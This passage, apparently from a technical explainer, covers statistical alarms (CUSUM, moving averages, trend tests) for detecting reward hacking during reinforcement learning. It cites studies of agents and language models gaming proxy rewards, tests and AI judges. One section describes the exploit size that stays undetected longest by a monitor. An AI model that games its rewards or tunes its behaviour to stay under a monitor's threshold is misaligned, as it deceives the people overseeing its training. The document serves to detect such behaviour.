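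If a = −0.01 and b = 0.2, for example, the exploit dies out while its share is below 5% and spreads once its share is above that. It could stay rare for a long time until chance or a change in a carried it past that point. Its growth rate would then increase as it spread. In practice, a and b change during training, so the formula doesn't give a fixed tipping point. Even so, a long period with no growth is weak evidence that an exploit will stay rare.

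Growth also looks more sudden when checkpoints are further apart. With k = 0.05 per step and a checkpoint every 50 steps, the robot's exploit would appear in 0.1%, 1.2%, 13%, 64% and 96% of episodes at successive checkpoints. The average return would rise from 1,026 at the third checkpoint to 1,129 at the fourth, which would look like a jump in the log. With a checkpoint at every step, the same exploit would add at most 2.5 points to the average return between checkpoints.

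The ten-checkpoint baseline easily catches the widely spaced version, with a gap of about 12 standard errors at the fourth checkpoint. But the high checkpoints then enter the baseline, and after about nine alarms in a row the rule stops raising them, even though the exploit is in every episode. Leaving flagged checkpoints out of the baseline, as the network detector did with flagged traffic, keeps the alarm on until someone responds. This change makes almost no difference for the exploit that gains 1 point per checkpoint, because the rule hardly ever flags its checkpoints.

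## Adding up evidence over checkpoints: cumulative sums, moving averages and trend tests

A rule that judges each checkpoint separately ignores the evidence that accumulates when a gain lasts. Suppose the invented robot uses a 40-point exploit in a quarter of its episodes, which raises its checkpoint means by 10 points, or one standard error. If the alarm fires at three standard errors above the baseline of 1,000 (1,030), each checkpoint has a 2.3% chance of triggering it. But ten such checkpoints average about 1,010, and the standard error of that average is 10/√10 ≈ 3.2, so the average is more than three standard errors above the baseline.

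### The cumulative sum

The standard way to combine this evidence is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954 in *Continuous Inspection Schemes*. After each checkpoint t, the engineer works out z(t), the number of standard errors by which the checkpoint's mean exceeds a fixed baseline, and updates a running total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − k).

The total starts at 0, and the alarm fires when it exceeds h. For the robot, z is (mean − 1,000)/10, and the examples use k = 0.5 and h = 5. The table shows eight invented checkpoints.

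| Checkpoint | Mean return | z | z − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,003 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,012 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 994 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,015 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1,018 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 1,009 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 1,022 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 1,014 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 5.3 |

The alarm fires at the eighth checkpoint, although no mean came near 1,030.

Bourazas (2026) explains in the lecture notes *Statistical Process Control* why the formula needs k and the reset to zero. Even without an exploit, a plain running total of deviations wanders further from zero as training goes on. Subtracting k makes the total fall on average while returns are normal. The reset keeps the total from building up a deficit that would delay the alarm for a later exploit.

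The best k is half the shift that the engineer most wants to catch, so k = 0.5 is best for a shift of one standard error, or 10 points. A checkpoint mean of 1,005 is equally likely from a robot that averages 1,000 and from one that averages 1,010, so it leaves the total unchanged. Any higher mean is more likely from the robot that averages 1,010, so it adds to the total.

The total also gives a rough estimate of when the exploit started, which is the checkpoint after the total was last zero. In the table that is checkpoint 4, so the engineer would know which videos to watch first. The estimate can easily be off by a few checkpoints. In an example from Bourazas, the mean shifted at the 11th measurement and the alarm fired at the 13th, but the total was last zero at the 7th, so the estimated start would be the 8th.

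### How long the alarm takes

The average run length is the average number of checkpoints until the alarm fires. If there is no exploit, it measures the time to a false alarm, so longer is better. If an exploit is present from the first checkpoint, it measures the detection delay.

The rule with k = 0.5 and h = 5 has an average run length of about 465 when it is used to detect both rises and falls, according to *Memory-based charts* in the documentation for the charting package shewhartr. Using it to detect only rises roughly doubles that to 930. Even so, nearly one honest run in five would produce a false alarm within 200 checkpoints.

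The next table compares this rule with a single-checkpoint alarm at 1,030. I calculated the figures for lasting rises that begin all at once.

| Lasting rise in average return | Checkpoints until alarm, one at a time | Checkpoints until alarm, cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 741 | 930 |
| 2.5 points | 336 | 140 |
| 5 points | 161 | 38 |
| 10 points | 44 | 10 |
| 20 points | 6 | 4 |
| 40 points | 1.2 | 2 |

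For the 10-point rise, the cumulative sum is about four times as fast, the same ratio that SAS's *Cusum Charts Compared with Shewhart Charts* gives for a shift of one standard deviation. For the 40-point rise it is slightly slower, because one extreme checkpoint usually isn't enough to push the total past 5. Running both alarms covers large and small shifts but causes a few more false alarms.

Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that Page's cumulative sum has the shortest worst-case average delay of any rule with at least as long an average time to a false alarm. The worst case is taken over every possible starting time for the change and every possible history before it. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, had already proposed simple rules that come close to the best possible delay when false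 alarms are very rare. Moustakides's proof assumes that the measurements are independent and that the engineer knows how returns are distributed before and after the change.

Even an optimal cumulative sum can be slow to detect a shift. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, calculated the delay for several sizes of shift, using a cumulative sum tuned to each size. Their results, in the robot's units, are as follows.

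| Lasting rise | Delay with a false alarm every 1,000 checkpoints | Delay with one every 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 819 | 5,637 |
| 1 point | 243 | 605 |
| 5 points | 31 | 49 |
| 10 points | 10 | 15 |

The pattern follows from formulas for a process under continuous observation, which Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, use as their starting point. If δ is the shift in standard errors, then

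time to a false alarm = (2/δ²) × (e^H − H − 1),

detection delay = (2/δ²) × (e^−H + H − 1).

H is the threshold h multiplied by the size of the shift (H = δh). Raising H lengthens the time to a false alarm exponentially but the detection delay only linearly. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds about 4.6/δ² checkpoints to the delay (roughly 5 for a 10-point shift and 18 for a 5-point one). The size of the shift affects the delay more, since halving it from 10 points to 5 roughly triples the delay in the table, from 10 checkpoints to 31 or from 15 to 49.

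Ramtin and colleagues show that when the shift δ is as small as about one divided by the square root of the false-alarm time, the detection delay becomes comparable to the false-alarm time. With a false alarm every 1,000 checkpoints, that is a rise of about 0.3 points, which even a perfectly tuned alarm would take around 560 checkpoints to catch. An alarm at that point is almost no evidence of a real rise, because a false alarm could easily have occurred by then.

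Ramtin and colleagues considered an adversary who wants to stay undetected for as long as possible. They calculated the damage done before detection, the shift multiplied by the delay, and found that it peaks at a small shift but not at the smallest. The table shows the same pattern. With a false alarm every 1,000 checkpoints, the 10-point rise gains about 100 points before the alarm, the 1-point rise 243 and the 0.1-point rise 82. The robot's exploit could, by chance, be close to the size that gains the most before an alarm.

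### A baseline that is slightly wrong

All these figures depend on the engineer knowing the honest average exactly. An error in that average affects the cumulative sum much more than it affects a single-checkpoint rule, because the sum adds the same error at every checkpoint.

Suppose the baseline is the mean of ten clean checkpoints and is one standard error too low, or about 3 points. The average time to a false alarm then falls from 930 checkpoints to about 95. With 100 clean checkpoints, one standard error is 1 point, and a baseline that much too low reduces the average time only to about 415 checkpoints.

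The baseline has to come from the same training run, because honest runs of the robot settle at averages that differ by about 70 points. If the baseline came from other runs, an honest run that settled 70 points higher would be seven standard errors above it, and the total would usually pass 5 at the first checkpoint.

An example in shewhartr's documentation shows, probably by accident, how a contaminated baseline can distort control charts. It contains 80 simulated values, with a shift of half a standard deviation after the 40th. The charts estimated their baseline from all 80 values, including the shifted ones. The cumulative sum gave its first alarm at the 15th value and the single-value chart at the 10th, both well before the shift, while a moving-average chart never gave one.

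Correlation between checkpoints also causes more false alarms. Fresh evaluation episodes make the sampling noise independent, but the policy itself drifts up and down during training, so a slightly lucky version of the gait may last for several checkpoints. Bourazas gives a rule that should run for 200 measurements between false alarms, but runs for only 38 when consecutive measurements have a correlation of 0.5. The usual remedy is to fit a time-series model to clean data and apply the cumulative sum to the model's errors. But if the engineer keeps refitting that model during training, it can absorb a slow exploit just as a moving baseline does.

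### Moving averages

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) also combines checkpoints. Its formula is

A(t) = λ z(t) + (1 − λ) A(t − 1),

where λ is between 0 and 1 and A starts at 0. With λ = 0.1, the latest checkpoint has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, the one before that 8.1%, and so on. About half the weight falls on the last seven checkpoints.

The average varies less than a single checkpoint's return, so its threshold can be much lower. In the long run its standard deviation is √(λ/(2 − λ)), or 0.23 standard errors for λ = 0.1. A common threshold is 2.7 times that, or 0.62 standard errors. The robot's alarm would therefore fire when the weighted average of its returns passed about 1,006. The baseline stays fixed at 1,000, because using the moving average as the baseline would again let the baseline rise with the exploit.

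In *Comparison of EWMA, CUSUM and Shiryayev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting a Shift*, Srivastava and Wu (1993) found the moving average less efficient than the cumulative sum when false alarms are rare. Their third method, Shiryaev-Roberts, suits changes that come long after monitoring begins, but its advantage is small. For a 1-point shift with a false alarm every 1,000 checkpoints, Moustakides and colleagues put its average delay for late changes at 194 checkpoints, compared with 206 for the cumulative sum. An engineer who finds a moving average easier to read off a training log loses little by using one.

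### Slow rises

The optimality results apply to a shift that arrives all at once and stays the same size. A gradual exploit keeps growing, so it is harder to detect early on and easier to detect later.

Suppose the exploit adds 1 point per checkpoint and the honest average stays at 1,000. Ignoring noise, z rises by 0.1 at each checkpoint. For the first five checkpoints, z doesn't exceed k, so the total stays at zero. The total then grows by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on. At checkpoint 15, when the robot's average return is 1,015, the total reaches 5.5 and the alarm fires. The ten-checkpoint moving baseline described earlier had only a 28% chance of giving an alarm within 50 checkpoints.

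Published calculations that include noise agree closely. Knoth's help page for a statistics package, *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift*, reproduces figures for k = 0.5 and a slightly higher threshold of 5.62, which gives a false alarm about every 1,730 checkpoints. Knoth's other help page for the package, *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift*, has matching figures for a moving average with λ = 0.11. The last column multiplies the cumulative sum's delay by the rate of the rise.

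| Rise per checkpoint | Delay, cumulative sum | Delay, moving average | Total rise by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 275 | 253 | 3 points |
| 0.1 points | 62 | 59 | 6 points |
| 1 point | 15 | 14 | 15 points |
| 5 points | 5.5 | 5.6 | 28 points |

On a flat baseline, a rise that is ten times slower takes only about four times as long to detect, whereas shrinking a sudden shift from 10 points to 1 multiplied the delay by 24. A slow exploit is also smaller when the alarm fires, so gradual growth does much less to hide an exploit than it first appears. The choice of k hardly matters. With the same false-alarm time, the delay for a 1-point rise was between 14 and 16 checkpoints whether k was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.

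A cumulative sum improves less on a single-checkpoint rule when the exploit's growth speeds up. In the growth model, suppose the 200-point exploit starts in 0.1% of episodes and spreads at k = 0.05 per step, with a checkpoint at every step. Ignoring noise, the cumulative sum fires at about step 82, when 6% of episodes contain the exploit. The return passes 1,030 at about step 103, when 15% do.

A trend test looks for the rise directly. It fits a straight line to the last n checkpoint means and fires if the slope is too steep to be noise. The slope's standard error is

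10 × √(12/(n³ − n))

points per checkpoint, or 1.1 for 10 checkpoints, 0.39 for 20 and 0.21 for 30. A slope of 1 point per checkpoint therefore stands out by three standard errors after about 23 checkpoints. This is slower than the cumulative sum, but the test needs no clean baseline, only a stretch in which honest returns would have stayed level.

### When the robot is also learning

In real training, returns change even without an exploit. Suppose the robot has no exploit, but its gait improvements add 5 points to its return per checkpoint. Then z rises by 0.5 each time, and the total goes 0, 0.5, 1.5, 3, 5. It reaches the threshold at the fifth checkpoint, when the average return is only 1,025. The alarm therefore flags honest progress after about five checkpoints, though it took 15 to catch the exploit.

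The engineer could raise h until learning no longer triggers the alarm. If the gait improves for 40 checkpoints, the total reaches 390, so h would have to be higher than that. An exploit that adds 1 point per checkpoint to a level baseline would then go unnoticed until about checkpoint 93.

It seems more sensible to subtract the learning trend and apply the cumulative sum to what is left. But suppose the exploit has been growing from the start. The average return at checkpoint t is then

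1,000 + 5t + t = 1,000 + 6t.

A straight line fitted to these returns has a slope of 6, not 5. Subtracting the line removes the exploit along with the learning and leaves only noise, so the cumulative sum does not detect the exploit. More episodes don't help, because they only make the estimate of 6 more precise.

If the engineer knows that the first 50 checkpoints were clean, they can fit the line to those and extend it. An exploit that starts at checkpoint 51 then raises the return above the line by 1 more point per checkpoint, and the alarm should fire after about 15 more checkpoints. However, the alarm would fire just as quickly if honest progress sped up from 5 to 6 points per checkpoint. Progress is more likely to slow down as the robot approaches the best it can do. If honest progress drops to 4 points per checkpoint while the exploit adds 1, the return stays on the old line and the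 alarm never fires.

Subtracting the average learning curve of several honest runs would leave the exploit's gains in the data, since that curve doesn't include them. But runs with different seeds stay above or below the average for many checkpoints, and the cumulative sum would add up those differences as if they were an exploit. The method would work only if runs learned at very similar rates, and on most tasks they don't.

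### Using the rewards inside each episode

So far each episode has contributed one number, its total reward. The individual rewards within an episode contain more information, but an engineer can't simply feed them into a cumulative sum, because they aren't independent. A simulated cheetah that stumbles, for example, is likely to run slowly for a while. Greenberg and Mannor found that correlations between the rewards of a trained HalfCheetah policy lasted for hundreds of time steps, and that the amount of noise changed over the course of the episode.

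Their test treats the whole episode as one measurement with many parts. From trusted episodes it estimates the average reward at each moment and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each moment's reward varies and how the moments vary together. For a loss spread evenly over the episode, the best statistic is the weighted sum

1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x,

where x is the list of rewards and 1 is a list of ones. If the moments are independent, this simply divides each reward by its variance. Greenberg and Mannor proved that the weighting is optimal when the rewards follow a joint bell curve. Without that assumption, given enough episodes, it is still at least as powerful as the plain mean.

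Suppose the first half of the invented robot's episode is steady, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the second half is noisy, with a standard deviation of 99.5. If the halves are independent, the total still has a standard deviation of 100. An exploit that adds 20 points to each half raises the total by 0.4 standard deviations but the weighted sum by 2.0. The plain total would need 25 times as many episodes to give equally strong evidence.

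If the exploit earns all 40 points in the noisy half, weighting makes it harder to detect. The weighted sum moves by only 0.04 standard deviations, a tenth of the shift in the plain total. Greenberg and Mannor saw a similar problem when they lengthened a pendulum's pole. Some rewards fell, but the heavily weighted ones rose slightly, and their basic test had trouble detecting the change. The only test that worked for every change they tried ran three tests in parallel, including one on the plain mean.

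They also needed a way to set the threshold, since the usual tables assume independent measurements. They drew whole episodes at random from the trusted set, which preserved the correlations within each episode, and strung them together into thousands of simulated monitoring periods, each 30 or 50 episodes long. They then chose the threshold that would have given a false alarm in 5% of those periods. On new episodes from the unchanged environments, the actual false alarm rates were close to 5%.

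As with the pendulum, the weighted tests detected every increase in the penalty for effort in HalfCheetah and a simulated humanoid. The plain mean, a cumulative sum and a standard multivariate test (Hotelling's) all had very poor detection rates. These simpler tests sometimes did better with the first 100 steps of a HalfCheetah episode than with ten full episodes of 1,000 steps, because the later steps added more noise than evidence. A 30% increase in the penalty showed up quickly in a window of the last five episodes, but a 10% increase needed the 50-episode window.

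The test assumes that the policy has finished training. The trusted episodes describe how one policy collects its reward, and a policy that is still learning changes the averages and correlations at every update. The test would detect those changes very efficiently, but most of them would come from legitimate learning. Re-estimating Σ would take at least 300 episodes per checkpoint if the robot were as easy as HalfCheetah. Over 200 checkpoints, that is at least 60,000 episodes, three times what its engineers run now. Those episodes would also contain any exploit the policy had learned by then, so the test would treat it as normal.

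Greenberg and Mannor built the test for deployed agents, where a drop in reward may mean that something has broken. It could also help when an engineer moves the finished robot to a more accurate simulator. A policy that earned 200 of its 1,200 points from the foot-contact flaw would lose them there, and the test might detect the drop within a few episodes. But a policy that doesn't exploit the flaw could also lose 200 points if the floor is more slippery than the one it trained on.

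## Why the return cannot tell skill from exploit

A cumulative sum can detect a lasting rise of 10 points in about ten checkpoints, but it can't show whether the robot has learned to walk better or to use the flaw. A more sensitive test wouldn't help, because the training log doesn't contain the answer. Each episode's return is a sum of two parts:

proxy return = true return + exploited bonus.

The log contains only the total. Suppose two training runs of the invented robot both start at an average of 1,000 points. In one, a better gait adds g points to the true return. In the other, the gait is no better, but the foot-contact flaw adds a bonus of g points. If episodes vary equally and the gain arrives at the same pace in both runs, they are equally likely to produce any given series of logged returns.

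Every return alarm computes its score or verdict only from the series of returns, so it flags both runs equally often. Its AUROC for telling them apart is 0.5, no better than chance. The higher figures earlier for the robot, such as 0.92 for the 200-point exploit, came from comparing exploited episodes with episodes in which nothing had changed.

This also limits precision, the share of alarms that come from exploiting runs. In a hypothetical set of 100 runs, ten use the flaw to gain 200 points, 20 gain 200 points from a better gait, and 70 stay at the old average. If the engineer compares each with five honest runs, a threshold of 1,100 flags about nine of the exploiting runs, 18 of the runs with a better gait and seven of the rest, so precision is about 27%. A threshold of 1,232 removes nearly all the false alarms from unchanged runs, but precision rises only to 33%. No threshold can do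 better than one in three, because runs with a better gait outnumber exploiting runs two to one and the alarm flags both kinds at the same rate.

Wang, Hao and colleagues express an AI judge's score as the same kind of sum. They could measure the bonus in CHERRL only because they had added it themselves.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a more general result for agents whose observed reward, between 0 and 1, may be wrong in some states. For every possible true reward R, the opposite reward, 1 − R, would produce exactly the same observations with a matching pattern of errors. In their example, a house robot gets full reward for standing in the shower. That reward may be an error, but so may the reward for baking cakes, and the robot cannot find out which.

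In this proof the observations include every state and action, so even a complete log isn't enough to tell skill from exploit without some assumption about the true reward. It helps to assume that the designers have made sure the reward is correct in certain states, such as those inside the lab. A robotics engineer knows a good deal about the true reward, such as what walking looks like, but none of that knowledge comes from the return.

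The return can still support a bet. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for a bonus that is independent of the true return. If both follow bell curves, then on average

extra true return = extra proxy return × V / (V + B),

where V is the variance of the true return, B is the variance of the bonus, and "extra" means above average. If the robot's true return varies between runs with a standard deviation of 70 and its bonus with one of 35, a run that scores 100 points above average owes 80 of them to better walking. But the returns reveal only V + B. A true return that varies by 35 and a bonus that varies by 70 would give the same total, and then only 20 of the 100 points would be real.

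### Knowledge that could break the tie

An engineer may be able to tell the two runs apart by knowing more than the returns, such as a ceiling on honest returns, separate figures for each part of the reward, a difference in spread, or the usual learning curve for honest runs.

The robot's ceiling of 1,600 is too high to separate two runs that average 1,200, but it becomes more useful as legitimate walking improves. Once the legitimate gait averages 1,500, a 200-point exploit raises the average to 1,700, above the ceiling. A ceiling therefore works best for agents already close to their physical limits.

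The robot's reward has only one part, but the designer could add a penalty for motor effort and log it separately. If speed then rose by 20% with no change in effort, the floor might be doing some of the pushing, though a more efficient gait would produce the same result. The log also has no entry for any goal the designer forgot to include in the reward.

The spread of returns helps if the bonus varies between episodes. If the bonus has a standard deviation of 60 and is independent of the true return, the overall standard deviation rises from 100 to √(100² + 60²) ≈ 117. An estimate from 100 episodes has a standard error of about 7, so one checkpoint is weak evidence of a change and ten together leave little doubt. But a faster legitimate gait might also vary more, for instance because the robot sometimes trips, so the engineer would have to know in advance which spread goes with which cause.

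### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the founding experiments on how this changes as agents become more capable. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes. They trained agents on each proxy and measured the true reward separately. To vary capability, they mainly changed the neural networks' parameter counts, by factors of 100 to 10,000.

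| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
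| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Measures health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In the clearest case, the reward is average speed, and the agent controls some of the cars, including ones that need to merge onto a highway from a ramp. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their own cars on the ramp. The highway cars, which greatly outnumber the ramp cars, no longer had to make room, so average speed rose. But the average commute became much longer because some passengers never got onto the highway.

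In a hypothetical example, 20 highway cars and two ramp cars all drive at 8 m/s, so the average speed is 8 m/s. If the ramp cars stop and the others speed up to 10 m/s, the average rises to about 9.1 m/s. A designer would hope to see this 14% improvement from a better traffic controller, and it breaks no physical limit.

In the glucose case, the true reward fell without a sudden change. The proxy measured the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, while the true reward was the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger network used enough extra insulin to raise the overall cost. Whether this is an exploit is debatable, since the patient was safer. It counts as one only because the researchers chose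 cost as the true reward, and that information isn't available to an alarm.

A return alarm would do worse in two other experiments, because the proxy reward barely moved and there was no rise to detect. In the traffic environment, Pan and colleagues rounded the agent's accelerations to a coarse or a fine scale while keeping the network the same size. With finer control, the proxy reward stayed roughly level and the true reward fell. In the COVID environment, more testing of the population gave the agent better information, and it earned about the same proxy reward but a slightly lower true reward.

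The proxies weren't obviously bad, either. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 episodes, once early in training and once at the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower at the later checkpoint but usually still high. Of the cases they tested, only the one that rewarded average speed in merging traffic had a negative correlation.

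A correlation within one checkpoint shows only whether episodes with higher proxy returns also tend to have higher true returns. The robot gains a 200-point bonus from the flaw but loses 190 points to its slower gait, so its true average drops to 810. If the bonus is the same in every episode, the correlation between its proxy and true returns is exactly 1. If the bonus varies with a standard deviation of 50, the correlation is still 0.89.

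The researchers wrote these rewards to be flawed, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often real rewards go wrong. The count also depends on which capability they varied. In Riverraid, underpenalising jerky movement did no harm as networks grew, but longer training on that kind of proxy first raised the true reward, then lowered it. The sudden changes appeared between separately trained networks of different sizes, so a single run may not show a jump between checkpoints.

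### Why true reward peaks while the proxy keeps rising

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning, it usually refers to a true reward that first rises along with the proxy and then falls. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in 19.3% of their experiments. The experiments used small artificial environments, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems, with randomly drawn true rewards and proxies at varying distances from them.

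They also explain this geometrically. A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each return rises steadily in a fixed direction across it. Training moves the policy roughly in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. If the two directions are less than 90° apart and the policy starts inside the solid, training at first raises both returns. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it, which may lower the true return.

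A simplified robot shows the same effect. It starts at rest and can divide a fixed amount of effort between walking and using the flaw. Only walking counts towards the true return. In the first case, full effort earns 600 points from walking or 1,200 from the flaw. In the second, these values are swapped. Training first increases both activities in proportion to the points they earn, until all the effort is in use. After that, the proxy return can rise only if effort moves from the activity that earns less to the one that earns more.

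| Stage | Proxy return, both cases | True return, flaw pays more | True return, walking pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effort runs out | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| End | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |

The two logs are identical, although one robot ends up walking as well as it can and the other ends up not walking at all. In both, the proxy return rises more slowly after the turn, which looks like an ordinary plateau.

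Karwowski and colleagues use the geometry to derive a rule for stopping early: training stops once the proxy return gained per unit of change in the policy falls below a limit that depends on the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. For the simplified robot, with the correct angles, the rule stops training in both cases when the effort runs out. This avoids a loss of 200 points of true return in the first case but misses a gain of 400 in the second. In the paper's experiments, the rule always prevented the fall but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also requires the angle, which can't be calculated from the proxy return. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgements of the true reward.

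Gao and colleagues measured the peak in language models. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then optimised language models against those. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, a standard measure of how far the model's behaviour has moved. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

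gold score = d × (α − β ln d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. By this formula the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is back where it started at e ≈ 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, and d itself grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If the gold score peaked at step 1,000, the formula would have the whole improvement gone by about step 2,700, while the log showed something close to a straight upward line.

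Independent noise in the proxy can't explain the fall, because it only reduces the true gain by a fixed share. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. They also couldn't find a formula that fit the proxy score satisfactorily. The gold score was easier to predict, but someone with only a return alarm doesn't have it.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, saw the same split in language models that learned to write code. The training tests had three loopholes, and a complete set of tests measured the true result. The pass rate on the training tests rose to 0.86, while the rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Before outright exploits took over, a growing share of solutions passed the training tests but only some of the complete ones, so a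 check for blatant cheating alone would have missed part of the decline.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the safe amount of optimisation to the data behind a learned reward. In their simplified model, a proxy that learns from M comparisons between answers can improve the true reward by at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

K is the KL divergence, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across answers, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given question. When every answer is relevant (p = 1), 3,000 comparisons can support a gain of at most about 4.2σ, and 300,000 comparisons raise this limit only to 5.2σ. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit on true improvement, though the proxy score may keep climbing. A team with a learned reward therefore has a reason to stop at that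 point, even if the return looks normal.

### Exploits without a peak

An exploit can raise the return without lowering the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a change to a language model's instructions that raised its pass rate with an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new instructions used vocabulary the judge favoured. The system was no more precise at identifying defects than before, so almost all of the gain was in the bonus.

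True performance can even improve while an exploit spreads. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Its reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates the chance of success from images of the attempt. Over five training runs, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which the arm failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points.

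Before training, Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 across all attempts. Under gentle optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average, and both of these were above it by almost the same amount. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures, in which the arm achieved little, with both successes and wrong-drawer failures. Other reward models make the same mistake. *Robometer* (2026), the paper that introduced the model, reports that a rival, RoboReward, often gave full marks when a robot in a cluttered scene handled the wrong object.

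Luo and colleagues compared training rewards in an experiment much like the two runs in the opening argument. They further trained a partly trained arm on either Robometer or the simulator's own measure of task progress. Robometer's average score rose by 0.061 in the Robometer group and 0.056 in the other, a difference well within the margin of error. Wrong-drawer failures rose by 3.8 points in the Robometer group and fell by 1.6 in the other. The researchers could tell the groups apart because they read the drawers' positions from the simulator.

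From a different starting point, a large gain in score wasn't a reliable sign of the exploit. The score rose by 0.137 after training on Robometer and by only 0.062 after training on the simulator's measure of completion. But it also rose by 0.127 after training on a corrected version of Robometer, with hardly any increase in wrong-drawer failures.

The problem also appeared on a real arm. In 120 trials per group, the policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 10.0% for those trained on completion. Their success rates were 17.5% and 20.0%, respectively.

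A rising return often reflects real improvement. In *Countdown-Code*, six of the eight off-the-shelf models never learned the exploit and got better at the actual task instead, so treating every rise as an exploit would have been wrong for most of them.

### When honest progress is predictable

The argument that the return cannot distinguish a better gait from an exploit assumes that both were equally plausible beforehand. If an engineer can forecast how fast the return improves without an exploit, a return above that forecast is evidence of one. The strength of that evidence depends on how accurate the forecast is.

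For the robot's 40-point exploit to stand out by three standard deviations, the total uncertainty has to be below 40/3 ≈ 13.3 points. The checkpoint mean has a standard error of 10 points, so the forecast error has to be below √(13.3² − 10²) ≈ 9 points. The engineer would have to predict the honest average to within about 1%. A 200-point exploit allows a forecast error of about 66 points, still slightly less than the 70 points by which honest runs of the robot differ.

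Some training curves are predictable. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted curves to the first 30% of language models' training in mathematics, and these curves closely matched the rest. An engineer could forecast a robot's return in the same way, provided the first 30% of its training was free of reward exploits.

The choice of curve can matter more than the fit, though. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares a curve that keeps rising with the logarithm of computing power to one that levels off. The curves diverged only when the researchers extrapolated them. A model trained on mathematics then followed the rising curve more closely, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. An engineer who used the wrong curve would get a false alarm in the first case and a forecast high enough to hide an exploit in the second.

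The episode return is also hard to forecast. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) found that the mean return extrapolated poorly in two games, Starpilot and Craftax, while an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players, worked much better. They ran all the agents on the same levels, counted the agent with the higher return as the winner of each level, and calculated ratings from the results. The ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of computing power, and forecasts remained accurate for agents trained with up to 100 times more computing power.

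An exploit also raises the Elo score, because it wins levels. If episodes vary independently, the robot with the 40-point exploit beats one without it about 61% of the time, which is worth about 79 points on the usual Elo scale. In Starpilot, ten times the computing power added about 241 points, so at that rate the exploit would look like roughly doubling the computing power. An accurate forecast of the score could expose the exploit, but Zheng and colleagues trained ten agents for each configuration to make theirs, and they argue that the regularities it relies on won't exist in every environment.

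Forecasting is therefore realistic for a team that repeatedly trains the same robot on the same task with the same settings, has checked the earlier runs for exploits, and gets similar results each time. The steadied walker that Bjorck and colleagues studied would qualify, since the standard deviation across its runs was only 6 points. Forecasting is harder for a new task or a much larger network. Pan and colleagues warn that extrapolating trends can't catch every case of reward hacking, because some of their agents changed strategy abruptly once the network passed a certain size. A forecast based on the smaller networks would not have predicted that the cars would stop on the ramp.

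## Checks that look beyond the return, and what to do when one fires

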